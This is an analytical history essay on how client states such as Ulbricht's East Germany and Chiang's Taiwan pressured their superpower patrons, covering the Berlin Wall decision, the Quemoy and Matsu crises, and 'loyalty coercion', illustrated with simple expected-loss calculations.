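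The dispute was over the border between East and West Berlin. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside what became East Germany. East Germany sealed its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still walk or take a train from East Berlin to West Berlin. From there, Western planes flew refugees to West Germany.

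### Why Moscow kept the border open

In March 1953, two weeks after Stalin's death, his successors rejected Ulbricht's proposal to close the border inside Berlin. They called it "politically unacceptable and grossly simplistic," according to Harrison (2004), in *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961*. They expected it to anger Germans on both sides and complicate Soviet relations with the three Western powers. Khrushchev also worried that a barrier to keep people in would look like a defeat for socialism.

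The Soviet leaders preferred to give East Germans fewer reasons to leave. In early June they ordered Ulbricht to adopt a "New Course", with milder treatment of farmers, churchgoers, small business owners and others. The uprising began two weeks later. The authorities then closed the Berlin border for several weeks, and three senior Soviet officials in the city advised keeping it closed for longer. The Soviet leaders therefore knew they could close the border, but they chose to reopen it.

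### How Ulbricht kept the pressure on

For much of the next several years, Khrushchev urged Ulbricht to follow New Course policies, but Ulbricht resisted because he feared losing control if he relaxed his rule. In *Research in Former Soviet and East German Archives on the Cold War*, Harrison (1998) calls Ulbricht's method "the power of nonimplementation" and thinks his fear was probably justified.

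Clients often delay to keep things as they are, but Ulbricht's delay narrowed Khrushchev's choices. Khrushchev had three ways to deal with the refugees. He could make East Germany a better place to live, which required Ulbricht's cooperation; reach an agreement with the West about Berlin, which required the consent of Western governments; or close the border, which Ulbricht was eager to do. Ulbricht refused to carry out the milder policies needed for the first option, which left Khrushchev with the other two.

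Ulbricht's own program meanwhile drove people out. In July 1958 his party announced that East Germans would consume more per head than West Germans by 1961, and that the country would complete its transition to socialism. The leadership hoped this would persuade people to stay, but a deputy interior minister told the Soviet embassy that it had the opposite effect. In 1959 and 1960 Ulbricht forced farmers into collectives, and many of them left too.

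Harrison counts 120,230 refugees from East Germany in 1959 and 182,278 in 1960. West German reception centers, whose counts were somewhat higher than hers, registered about 331,000 in 1953 and between 184,000 and 279,000 in each of the next five years. More than 100,000 people left in the first half of 1961 and another 30,000 in July. Until that July, people were leaving no faster than in the mid-1950s, when Moscow had tolerated the departures.

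The number of refugees alone therefore does not explain why Moscow changed its mind in 1961. The losses had accumulated, and they included many people whom East Germany could not easily replace. In August 1958 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet official responsible for relations with other ruling Communist parties, warned that departures among the intelligentsia had risen by 50 percent in a year. Ulbricht's government blamed higher pay in the West, but the refugees mostly gave political reasons. A passport law of December 1957 reduced total departures but raised the share through Berlin from 60 percent in 1957 to well over 90 percent by the end of 1958, so closing the border in that one city would now stop almost everyone.

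A Western intelligence official later claimed that Ulbricht's party had encouraged people to flee to strengthen its case for closing the border. The claim is secondhand. Ulbricht wanted collective farms anyway, and the exodus they caused put pressure on Moscow whether or not he intended it.

### The ultimatum and the border guards

On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to start negotiating a German peace treaty and the conversion of West Berlin into a demilitarized "free city". Otherwise he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes between West Berlin and West Germany. East Germany could then stop the refugee flights.

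Ulbricht had been asking for a tougher line, but Harrison finds no significant evidence that he forced Khrushchev into the ultimatum. Moscow was still giving the orders that autumn. East Germany's September 1958 note to the four powers about a peace treaty followed Soviet instructions almost word for word.

Khrushchev used West Berlin mainly to pressure the West into accepting the division of Germany, while Ulbricht wanted the city itself. In June 1959, while foreign ministers from both sides were negotiating in Geneva, Khrushchev told Ulbricht that he did not know whether he would ever sign the separate treaty. He valued the threat of signing it as a sword of Damocles over the West, according to a record published alongside Selvage's *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. Ulbricht agreed at the time that East Germany's economy was not ready for a confrontation. Khrushchev let his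 deadline pass. When a summit in Paris broke down in May 1960 over an American spy plane, he announced that he would wait for the next American president.

Ulbricht then began to act on his own. In September 1960 his guards demanded identification from Walter Dowling, the American ambassador to West Germany, as he entered East Berlin. Western diplomats had previously shown their papers only to Soviet guards, and Ulbricht had not told Moscow about the change. An astonished Soviet diplomat asked the East Germans for an explanation, then returned three days later because the first answer had not satisfied him. Ulbricht defended the checks in a letter to Khrushchev that October, arguing that officials of a country that refused to recognize East Germany should have to identify themselves to enter its capital.

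The guards gave Ulbricht a lesser form of Rhee's power to disrupt his patron's diplomacy. A quarrel between a guard and an American diplomat could become a confrontation just as Khrushchev was hoping for talks. Moscow could have overruled the guards, but doing so in public would have undermined its argument that East Germany was a sovereign state. In October the Soviet embassy learned that the East Germans were also considering ending free movement across the city, and it recommended high-level talks with them in its report.

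### The meeting in Moscow and the trip to Beijing

Khrushchev and Ulbricht met in Moscow on 30 November 1960, three weeks after John F. Kennedy won the American presidential election. Khrushchev had promised the West not to change anything in Berlin before a summit, and he told Ulbricht to wait. If the West rejected both a peace treaty and a temporary arrangement for West Berlin, he said, the Soviet Union and East Germany would sign a separate treaty in 1961.

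Ulbricht at first rejected this date because he expected West Germany to respond with a trade embargo that his economy could not survive. Khrushchev then promised large-scale help and told him that East Germany's needs were "also our needs". But Alexei Kosygin, the head of Soviet economic planning, warned that the East Germans were asking for about $500 million in hard currency, and Khrushchev refused their request for 68 tons of gold. He also admitted he had not known how heavily East Germany depended on West German trade. Ulbricht had thus turned his country's weakness into a Soviet commitment to support it, in return for promising to leave the Berlin border alone.

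Ulbricht soon applied more pressure. On 18 January 1961 he sent Khrushchev a fifteen-page letter pointing out that two years had passed since the ultimatum. Kempe explains in *Berlin 1961* that Ulbricht thought Kennedy would go to great lengths to avoid a confrontation during his first year in office. Also on 18 January, an East German delegation arrived unexpectedly in Moscow on its way to Beijing for a month-long visit.

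The delegation assured the Soviets that it would discuss only economic matters. But on 30 January it met the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, and they compared the problems of West Berlin and Taiwan. Chen declared full support for East Germany's Berlin policy. Horst Brie, an East German diplomat in Beijing at the time, later told Harrison that his party's leaders tended to use their relationship with China when bargaining with Moscow.

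Ulbricht could not change sides, but the trip threatened Khrushchev's standing. China was accusing Khrushchev of weakness toward the West, and a public complaint from East Germany would have supported the charge. China was more cautious in private. East German diplomats heard that the Chinese feared a separate peace treaty might lead to a major war, so Ulbricht could not count on Chinese help with his larger demand.

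### From the spring requests to the Wall

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its East European clients, met in Moscow in late March. According to Jan Sejna, a Czechoslovak official who later defected, Ulbricht asked for a barbed-wire barrier in Berlin. The allies turned him down but let him prepare one in secret. Harrison had found no documents on the meeting, so this account depends largely on Sejna's word. There is better evidence for the next request, which the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin, Mikhail Pervukhin, reported on 19 May. He said the East Germans wanted to "close the door to the West" at once, and complained that they did not always consider the interests of the whole socialist camp.

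Khrushchev made the East German leaders wait for his summit with Kennedy in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. Kennedy refused even a temporary agreement on Berlin, and Khrushchev responded with another six-month ultimatum. On 15 June Ulbricht invited Western reporters to a press conference and told them that nobody intended to build a wall. The number of refugees rose sharply. Harrison thinks Ulbricht probably meant to cause alarm and force Khrushchev to act. But Yuli Kvitsinsky, then a junior diplomat at the Soviet embassy, believed Ulbricht was simply repeating a remark by Khrushchev that he had read in a Soviet document.

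Kvitsinsky also recalled a meeting at Ulbricht's country house in late June or early July. Ulbricht told Pervukhin to warn Khrushchev that collapse was "inevitable" if the border stayed open, and that he would not accept responsibility for the consequences. Some time later Pervukhin passed on Khrushchev's consent. Ulbricht immediately explained how he would use barbed wire and divide the train stations, and the ambassador was surprised at how much Ulbricht had already worked out.

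In her 1998 paper, Harrison says Khrushchev agreed to the border closure in July, but in an earlier study she could not establish exactly when he decided. In mid-July Soviet officials were still telling East German visitors that they had no clear solution. By 26 July the Soviet foreign ministry had outlined a speech in which Ulbricht would propose closing the border. Ulbricht gave the speech to the leaders of the Warsaw Pact countries in Moscow in early August. East German forces put up barbed wire on the night of 12-13 August and began adding concrete blocks four days later.

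### How the threats worked together

Ulbricht's methods reinforced one another. His domestic policies made East Germany more likely to collapse, and his border guards made it more dangerous for Khrushchev to wait, because Ulbricht might start a confrontation before Khrushchev was ready. The trip to Beijing made losing East Germany more politically damaging for Moscow, which already considered the potential loss very serious. After the Vienna summit, Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's closest colleagues, told the East Germans that if socialism did not win in their country, "then we have not won."

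Ulbricht had less influence on the risks of agreeing to his request, which fell that summer mainly because of the Americans. After the Vienna summit, Khrushchev had little hope of an agreement that closing the border might spoil. In a speech on 25 July Kennedy promised to defend West Berlin but did not mention free movement between the two halves of the city. Five days later Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that he did not understand why the East Germans had not closed their border.

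Invented numbers can illustrate why the refugee crisis and the American signals could matter more together than separately. Suppose that in 1960 Moscow would have lost 40 by closing the border, and that leaving it open carried a 0.2 chance of losing East Germany, which was worth 100. Waiting was better, with an expected loss of 20. Suppose that by July 1961 the refugee crisis had raised the chance of collapse to 0.4, and American signals had reduced the loss from closing the border to 25. Closing it was now better, because the expected loss from waiting had risen to 40. Neither change alone would have made closing the better choice. Ulbricht was responsible for much of the higher risk of collapse but almost none of the fall in the loss from closing the border.

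The Wall also helped Khrushchev control his client. It stopped Ulbricht from gradually taking over Soviet functions at the border and reduced the aid East Germany needed.

### The treaty Ulbricht never got

On 15 September Ulbricht wrote to Khrushchev that closing the border was only the first step toward a peace treaty. Khrushchev replied that Ulbricht should avoid new measures in Berlin because talks with the Americans had begun. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for the treaty at the Soviet party congress. Two weeks later Ulbricht sent him a condescending thirteen-page letter. Ulbricht (1961), in *Letter from Ulbricht and the SED CC Delegation*, asked for another meeting on tactics and proposed further measures. Khrushchev never signed the treaty.

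Khrushchev had good reasons not to follow the Wall with a separate treaty with East Germany. The treaty would have given Ulbricht control of the Western access routes, and with it the power to start a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Wall had also deprived Ulbricht of his strongest argument for a treaty, because he could not credibly claim that his country would collapse without one once its citizens could no longer leave.

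### The case for Khrushchev being in charge

Other historians emphasize Khrushchev's own aims. Douglas Selvage's article introduces the Polish minutes of a meeting on 10 November 1958, at which Khrushchev explained the coming ultimatum to Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader. Khrushchev wanted to force the West to deal with East Germany, and he objected to West Germany's membership in NATO. He believed the West would not fight, because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. Selvage adds that Khrushchev was setting himself apart from defeated rivals, whom he accused of having wanted to give up East Germany. Marc Trachtenberg stresses Soviet fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and Harrison agrees that this mattered.

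Gomułka was reportedly shocked by the plan. Poland had been promoting a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, which required less tension with the West, while East Germany wanted recognition first. The two clients were asking Khrushchev for incompatible policies, and he chose the one that suited him. East German pressure is therefore harder to use as an explanation for the ultimatum, since Poland was pressing him for a different policy.

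Khrushchev controlled the timing for most of the crisis. Ulbricht tightened the rules at the border but did not close it until Khrushchev had met Kennedy and given permission.

Kvitsinsky told Harrison that, as far as he knew, Ulbricht's pressure explained 90 percent of the Soviet decision to build the Wall. His testimony is striking because he worked at the embassy, but he was a junior official there and was speaking three decades later, and former Soviet officials had reason to blame the East Germans. The East Germans blamed Moscow in turn, as Egon Krenz, their last Communist party leader, did when he was tried over deaths at the Wall. The records of the Soviet leadership's own meetings could show what persuaded Khrushchev, but they were still closed when Harrison did her early research.

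### The pericentric account

In 1997 the political scientist Tony Smith proposed a "pericentric" framework for the Cold War, in which junior allies and other states on the periphery helped drive events. Earlier revisionist historians had blamed the United States for the conflict. Harrison calls the pericentric approach a different kind of revisionism because it looks beyond both superpowers. In her version, allies mattered because they took actions their patrons had not ordered, and because the superpowers, worried about losing them, acted to keep them.

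Her paper draws on three other bodies of research in Russian archives. Kathryn Weathersby found that Kim Il Sung's lobbying of Stalin was essential to the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. Stalin feared that if he refused, Mao would support Kim's invasion of the South and make Stalin look like a timid revolutionary. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded that Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to defend Castro's revolution and keep Cuba from moving closer to China. Ilya Gaiduk found that North Vietnam acted far more independently of its two patrons than scholars had thought, and that its aims affected the length and intensity of the Vietnam War more than theirs did.

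These cases show different kinds of influence. Cuba's importance to Khrushchev helps explain why he put missiles there, but he proposed them himself and Castro accepted. North Vietnam's case mainly shows that patrons could not control a war they were paying for. Only Kim and Ulbricht clearly asked for a particular decision that their patron had previously refused.

Other historians focus on Asia, Africa and Latin America. Kent, in *Cold War and the periphery*, argues that these regions became the central arena of the conflict. That could be true even if local governments had little influence over the superpowers. Odd Arne Westad's history of the Cold War in the Third World comes closer to Smith's argument. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable Reviews, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2007), it examines how local leaders encouraged outside powers to intervene and helped them do so.

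The traditional reply is that the superpowers still made the important decisions. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that in a world with two dominant powers, each relies mainly on its own strength and can disappoint its allies without much risk. On this view, Ulbricht's influence came from the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. East Germany was poor and unpopular with its own people, and Khrushchev had to rescue it only because its failure would have counted as a Soviet defeat.

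This objection explains where a client's leverage comes from, but it does not show that the leverage was unimportant. Khrushchev cared about East Germany because of the Cold War, and Ulbricht used that concern to get something Khrushchev had resisted for years. A stronger objection is that clients are always asking for things, and historians tend to study the requests that preceded major events. They may therefore credit clients with decisions that patrons had their own reasons to make.

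### Telling pressure from a convenient request

Several kinds of evidence can show whether a client's pressure or the patron's own interests led to a decision. Records from before the client's campaign may show that the patron opposed the policy. The client's behavior may also have made refusal more harmful to the patron, or removed an alternative that the patron preferred. But if a client asks for the same thing for years and the patron agrees only after its own circumstances change, the change probably explains the decision better than the request does.

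In Berlin, the first two kinds of evidence support the claim that Ulbricht drove the decision to close the border. Moscow had refused to close it since 1953, and as late as 4 July 1961 Pervukhin recommended leaving it largely unchanged at first, even after a peace treaty. Ulbricht had also refused to moderate his policies, which undermined the Soviet alternative to closing the border. The evidence from timing is less clear, because Khrushchev agreed only after Kennedy had turned him down and the number of refugees had jumped. Ulbricht probably caused the border to close when it did, but Khrushchev had started the crisis for his own reasons. A milder East German leader might only have delayed the choice, since West Germany would still have been richer.

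The timing of the Korean War suggests that the patron drove the decision to attack. In 1949 Kim asked Stalin for permission to attack the South, and Stalin refused. By the time Stalin agreed, in early 1950, the Communists had won in China, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and American combat troops had left South Korea. Kim wanted to attack in both years, so his wishes cannot explain why Stalin changed his mind.

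Kim may also have influenced Stalin's decision by telling the Soviet ambassador in January 1950 that if he could not see Stalin, he would try to see Mao. Less than two weeks later, Stalin sent word that he was ready to help. If Weathersby is right about Stalin's insecurity, the prospect of Mao sponsoring the invasion made refusal riskier. But Kim could not have invaded on that scale without Soviet weapons, and Soviet advisers helped to plan the attack. Without Kim there might have been no invasion for Stalin to approve, but Stalin had much more freedom to refuse in 1950 than Khrushchev had in 1961. Stalin also made Mao's agreement a condition of his approval. When Kim's army was close to defeat that autumn, China sent troops to save it.

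## Tying the patron to exposed territory: Taiwan's offshore islands

The Korean War also rescued Chiang Kai-shek, who had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war. In June 1950 President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet to stop the Communists from invading the island. Chiang's government also held several groups of small islands close to the mainland, which the fleet had no orders to defend. In 1954-55 and again in 1958, American leaders considered fighting China, possibly with nuclear weapons, to keep Chiang from losing these islands.

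A client can turn a minor position into a major one by stationing so much of its army there that losing the position would endanger the client itself. Suppose Taiwan is worth 100 to the patron and an offshore island is worth 1. If the island has a small garrison, losing it might raise the chance of Taiwan's fall by 2 percentage points, so the patron's expected loss, including the island itself, would be 3. If a third of the client's army is on the island, losing it might raise that chance by 30 points, for an expected loss of 31. A patron that would not accept an expected loss of 20 to defend the island for its own sake now has a reason to. The client can create this pressure without making a threat, as long as it keeps its troops there and convinces the patron that it could not survive losing them.

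A patron in this position faces both entanglement and entrapment. The United States became entangled by arming the island garrisons and sending them advisers, which gave other governments reason to expect that it would defend the islands. This would have happened even with a cautious client. Entrapment would occur if Chiang packed the islands with troops so that Washington could not let them fall, or attacked the mainland to provoke a reply. The two were hard to separate in practice because American officials had encouraged some of the deployments they later complained about.

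### Two miles from the mainland

Quemoy, now usually called Kinmen, lies two miles from the port of Xiamen. Matsu is ten miles from Fuzhou, and both are about a hundred miles from Taiwan, according to the State Department history quoted in Past Daily's *September 11, 1958*. Chiang's guns could help keep an invasion fleet from using the two harbors, but Communist artillery could easily reach Quemoy.

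In September 1954 Quemoy had 40,000 regular soldiers, 11,000 guerrillas and only 6,000 civilians, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 213th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). The regulars were roughly a tenth of Chiang's army. By 1958 he had about 100,000 men on the offshore islands, around a third of his ground forces.

At the 1954 meeting, Vice President Richard Nixon asked how so many troops had ended up on Quemoy. CIA director Allen Dulles said most had gone there because of American encouragement. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the garrison had been about that size since Chiang lost the mainland. But he added that Washington had been urging Chiang to hold the islands since 1951 and had extended military aid to them in 1953, and he thought American prestige was "committed 100%". On either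 account, American policy had helped tie the United States to Quemoy, not only Chiang's maneuvering.

The Joint Chiefs agreed that Taiwan could be defended without the islands. Guerrillas had raided the mainland from them, but the raids had stopped a year earlier because they achieved little. Most of the Chiefs still wanted to defend the islands. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, did not think any of them was worth committing American forces to, and Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson did not want a war over "these doggoned little islands".

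The argument for fighting therefore rested on Nationalist morale. Radford thought an evacuation might cause a revolt and the loss of Taiwan. Allen Dulles doubted that losing the islands would have a very grave effect on the Nationalists in the long run. If he was right, the islands had little value to Washington. Bevin Alexander, in *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, regrets that nobody examined what their loss would have done to Nationalist morale.

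### A treaty with a gap in it

The meeting was six days after Communist guns began a heavy bombardment of Quemoy on 3 September. Robertson (1954), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, noted that China attacked despite a show of force by the Seventh Fleet off the Tachen Islands, another Nationalist group farther north. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, had also warned publicly that the United States might intervene.

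That month, John Foster Dulles argued in *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State* that Chiang could not hold Quemoy indefinitely unless the United States defeated China in a general war, and that the United States would probably be the first to use atomic weapons in such a war. He also warned that leaving American intentions uncertain while American aid and advisers remained on the island was creating "an implied obligation", and that Washington would lose more prestige if it later did not intervene. He suggested asking the United Nations Security Council to order a halt to the fighting.

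Chiang had proposed a defense treaty in December 1953, and he got one a year later. In the treaty, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955), each country declared that it would act against an armed attack on the other's territories in the area. On Chiang's side, these were Taiwan and the Pescadores, a nearby island group. The two governments could agree to add other territories. The Joint Chiefs thought this provision would leave Beijing unsure whether the treaty covered the offshore islands, according to the Office of the Historian's *Mutual Defense Treaty Between the United States and the Republic of China* (1954).

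Washington also wanted to keep Chiang from starting a war. On 10 December 1954 the two governments exchanged notes that made any use of force from territory he controlled "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency self-defense. He also could not move jointly equipped forces off Taiwan in numbers that would substantially weaken its defenses. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, noted that the wording applied to both sides and hoped this would make Chiang's government welcome its publication. He had already assured Eisenhower that the arrangement would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with China. The arrangement is a good example of what Victor Cha describes as using a treaty to control an ally. But the notes could not stop China from attacking the islands, and they left Chiang's existing garrisons in place.

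### A promise made and withdrawn

On 18 January 1955 Communist forces captured Yikiangshan, a small island near the Tachens. The next day George Yeh, Chiang's foreign minister, told Dulles that the Republic of China could not hold any of the offshore islands alone (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State*, 1955). Dulles then told Eisenhower over lunch that many people in the region assumed the United States would defend the islands, so its failure to do so looked like running away. He advised making American intentions clear and sticking to them (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation, The White House*, 1955).

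Washington did neither. Before the end of the month Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which allowed Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions", but did not name those positions. Dulles had told Yeh that if Chiang gave up the Tachens, Eisenhower would consider announcing that the United States would help defend Quemoy and Matsu. Instead, Eisenhower gave Chiang a private assurance on 31 January that applied only under the circumstances of the time. *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)* (1955) says that Chiang overcame strong opposition in his cabinet to the Tachen evacuation by citing the president's "personal word".

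In March Dulles and Eisenhower spoke publicly about using nuclear weapons if war broke out in the strait. Eisenhower told reporters on 16 March that he saw no reason not to use tactical nuclear weapons against military targets, as one would use a bullet. But a war over the islands had little support among America's allies and would have divided the American public. At a White House meeting on 1 April, Eisenhower said that withdrawing support immediately would probably cause Chiang's forces to collapse or change sides. Washington also had to decide whether to let Chiang bomb the airfields China was building opposite the islands. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* (Hoover, 1955) records the warning that the United States could be drawn into the fighting "whether it liked it or not."

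Eisenhower doubted that Taiwan's survival depended on the islands. On 5 April he wrote to Dulles that Chiang was gambling his whole position on two militarily weak island groups. If Chiang believed they were decisive, he added, Chiang's headquarters should be there. Eisenhower wanted Chiang to treat the islands as outposts, with smaller garrisons that could inflict heavy losses and then leave if necessary. But he insisted that nobody coerce Chiang, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the President and the Secretary of State* (1955).

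Radford and Robertson, who both sympathized with Chiang, took a different proposal to Taipei. On 24 April they told him that Eisenhower would no longer send American forces to defend Quemoy and Matsu. If Chiang evacuated the islands, the US Navy would help him stop shipments of war materials along the Chinese coast between Shantou and Wenzhou until China renounced the use of force against Taiwan. Karl Rankin, the American ambassador, thought the plan meant war, because China could not tolerate even a partial blockade by American ships.

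Chiang refused. He said his people would not follow him if he gave up the islands, and that even a child would then stop believing the Americans would help him hold Taiwan. He also doubted that the blockade would survive British objections. He had some reason to be suspicious, since he had evacuated the Tachens in return for a promise that had lasted less than three months. Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that he would probably have given the same answer in Chiang's place. Eisenhower was annoyed that his envoys had offered Chiang nothing between evacuation and a fight to the death. They had never explored the outpost idea with him.

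Chiang still had some hope of American help. Dulles (1955), in *Message From the Secretary of State to the Assistant Secretary of State*, expected him to gamble that China would either leave the islands alone or attack Taiwan at the same time, which would bring the Americans in. Yeh asked Washington not to announce that it had changed its mind, and Robertson supported him, warning that the news could cause an explosive reaction in Taiwan. Washington made no announcement, so Beijing still had to consider that the United States might intervene, even though Eisenhower had told Chiang not to expect it.

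On 23 April Zhou Enlai, China's premier, offered to negotiate with the United States, and the shelling died down without a settlement. Washington continued to enforce the December notes. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Embassy*, the State Department ruled that Chiang would violate the notes if he bombed the new airfields without American consent before China had used them to attack him.

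### The larger garrison of 1958

Over the next three years Chiang put more troops on the islands, the opposite of what Eisenhower had wanted. The notes gave Washington grounds to object only if the transfers substantially weakened Taiwan's defenses. The larger garrison made the loss of Quemoy more dangerous for Taiwan. A blockade could also do more damage because the garrison needed more food and ammunition.

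China began a massive bombardment on 23 August 1958. One of its generals, Su Yu, expected Washington to judge the risks too great and ask Chiang to withdraw, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Meaning of the Taiwan Strait Crisis*. Three days later Chiang told the new American ambassador, Everett Drumright, that gunfire, bombing and torpedo boats would soon cut off the islands, after which the garrison's morale would fail and China could easily take Quemoy. His defense minister wanted Washington to warn China publicly. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1958) shows that Drumright supported the warning and urged Washington to promise help to keep the sea route open. But as the meeting broke up, Chiang's prime minister quietly asked Drumright for steps to keep the crisis from becoming a large war, so at least one senior Nationalist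 was not trying to start a large war.

Washington agreed to escort the supply ships, but American warships stopped three miles from Quemoy. Washington's public position was less clear. On 4 September Dulles read reporters a vague statement, then spoke to them anonymously. The Spectator (1958) reported that this "high official" said the United States would hold Quemoy if Chiang could not, and the next day's newspapers treated that as American policy.

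On 6 September the Joint Chiefs asked for advance authority to send American aircraft against the mainland if China launched a major landing. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Eisenhower required his own approval for any such attack. At the same meeting, he wanted to definitely accept a new Chinese offer of talks.

The military had planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war. In 2021 Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, drew attention to censored passages in Morton Halperin's 1966 RAND study of the crisis. In them, General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor, proposed starting with small nuclear weapons against Chinese airfields. If that failed, the United States would have to strike as far north as Shanghai. Twining thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly retaliate with nuclear weapons against Taiwan, and possibly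 against Okinawa, but he argued that Washington had to accept these consequences if its policy was to defend the islands. The planning was inconsistent, however. The Air Force historian Jacob Van Staaveren found signs that American weapons policy was "not firm", and in *Air Operations in the Taiwan Crisis of 1958* he warned that poor preparation for a conventional war could leave Washington without a choice of weapons in a future crisis.

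The convoys were getting through by late September, and on 6 October China suspended the shelling. American leaders then turned to the size of the garrison. Dulles publicly called it "foolish" to have so many men on the islands, though Time's *Foreign Relation* reports that he soon played the remark down. Notes in the Eisenhower Library from a press briefing that autumn show why the president found the subject awkward. An aide suggested he tell reporters he had always thought there were too many troops on Quemoy. Eisenhower objected that they might ask why he had not told Chiang what to do. The notes continue, "is Chiang dictating our foreign policy or are we?"

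Dulles flew to Taipei to press for changes. The communique of 23 October stated that Chiang's government would rely mainly on peaceful means to recover the mainland. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles, Chiang Agree Not to Use* (1958) reported this as a public renunciation of force, although Chiang soon made clear that he might still use force if the mainland rose against the Communists. The communique also acknowledged, as Chiang had wanted for years, that under present conditions the defense of Quemoy and Matsu was closely related to the defense of Taiwan. In November Chiang agreed to remove at least 15,000 men from Quemoy in return for heavier artillery.

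### Whether Chiang maneuvered Washington

The garrison is the strongest evidence that Chiang tied the United States to Taiwan's offshore islands. Eisenhower's papers show that he wanted a smaller garrison in 1955, but Chiang enlarged it. That year Eisenhower told Chiang that he would not use American forces to defend the islands, but in 1958 the US Navy escorted supplies to them. Washington could have punished Chiang, who depended on it for weapons and money, but refrained because it feared that pressure would break the Nationalist morale it was trying to protect.

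Other historians think Eisenhower was in control. In their view, he left both China and Chiang unsure whether the United States would defend the islands, so that China would not attack and Chiang would not count on American help. The treaty's wording and the open-ended language of the Formosa Resolution support this view. Chiang also failed to achieve his larger goal of winning American support for a return to the mainland. The notes stopped him from bombing the airfields in 1955, and the United States avoided war in both crises.

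But the records show less planning than this account suggests. Dulles complained in January 1955 that uncertainty was hurting American prestige. The private promise that followed was fairly clear, and Washington concealed that it had withdrawn the promise partly because Taipei asked it to. In late April Eisenhower told Dulles that they were still "on the horns of the dilemma". Some of the ambiguity was deliberate, but some came from a question the administration had failed to settle. Washington had much more control over when Chiang could use force than over where he put his army, and being able to choose where to put it was enough to give him leverage.

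Mao also came to want the islands to stay in Chiang's hands. If Chiang withdrew to Taiwan, a hundred miles of sea would separate the two governments, and other countries could more easily treat them as two states. Eisenhower had told Dulles in April 1955 that Washington might eventually have to accept "two Chinas", an idea Mao and Chiang both rejected. In October 1958 Mao decided to leave Quemoy and Matsu alone, and described them as a noose around America's neck that he could tighten whenever he liked. China resumed the shelling later that month, but only on odd-numbered days, so that Chiang could supply his troops on even days.

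## The patron's fear for its reputation

When Eisenhower's advisers debated whether to defend Chiang's offshore islands, they worried partly about the effect on countries with no stake in the islands. Secretary of State Dulles warned in September 1954 that a retreat would have disastrous consequences in Korea, Japan and the Philippines as well as on Taiwan, according to Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020). A patron that believes its other allies and its enemies are watching has more to lose from refusing one client, because the refusal may damage its relations with all the others.

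That April, Eisenhower had compared the countries threatened by communism to a row of dominoes. Domino reasoning combines a physical claim with one about reputation. The physical claim is that a Communist victory in one country provides a base for attacking its neighbors. The claim about reputation can link countries on opposite sides of the world. President Lyndon Johnson made it when he said that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in American promises.

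### What the audience adds to the patron's loss

So far the patron has compared the cost of conceding, C, with the expected loss from refusing, p × L. Let R be the further loss it expects because other governments react. The concession condition becomes

C < p × (L + R).

Suppose a client wants fighter jets, and the patron would lose 10 by supplying them because that would spoil its talks with a rival power. If the patron refuses, the client has little to lose by publicly accusing it of betrayal, so it almost certainly will, and p is close to 1. The patron would lose 5 from a quarrel with this client, so it would refuse if that were the only loss. But it has seven other allies, each worth 50, and its leaders think the accusation would raise the chance of losing each one by 2 percentage points. That adds 7 × 50 × 0.02 = 7 to the expected loss from refusing, for a total of 12, so the patron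 supplies the jets.

If the leaders are wrong and the other allies would not have cared, the patron has given up 10 to avoid losing 5, but the client still has its jets. The client's leverage therefore depends on how the patron's leaders expect those allies to react.

Leaders seem to hold this belief more firmly than their conduct justifies. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes a finding by the political scientist Daryl Press that leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions when judging its threats still assume the enemy will judge their threats by their past actions. The article suggests that some of these leaders are really afraid of critics at home, who will call any concession weak. If so, part of R is a domestic political loss, and a client can exploit it even when no foreign government is paying attention.

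A concession has an audience too. Other clients may learn that complaining pays, which raises C.

### Claiming to be a mistreated friend

In *Arms for influence?*, Jennifer Spindel uses the term "loyalty coercion" for the deliberate use of this fear, in which a client attempts to extract resources by portraying its patron as abandoning or mistreating it. The client does not need to withhold a base or threaten to change sides.

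To exploit this fear, a client needs a patron that sees its commitments as linked and an audience whose opinion matters to the patron. The audience is usually the patron's other allies, who have to see themselves in the client's position. In the 1960s American officials feared that if they cut security assistance to West Germany, other Europeans would conclude that they could not rely on the United States either. Israel tried to present itself as a similar kind of ally, but the Europeans did not think that American treatment of Israel indicated how the United States would treat them. The audience can also be the patron's enemies. King Hussein of Jordan often told American officials that he might accept Soviet weapons, and they worried that leaving him unarmed would signal to Moscow that it could win him over.

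In Spindel's theory, the attempt's success depends on how the client has behaved. The client can contrast its record with how the patron is treating it if it has consulted the patron, backed its policies and perhaps helped in its wars, but not if it has worked against the patron. The patron can respond by defending its conduct in public or by doing something visible to disprove the complaint. Arms suit the second purpose well because they are more visible than financial aid.

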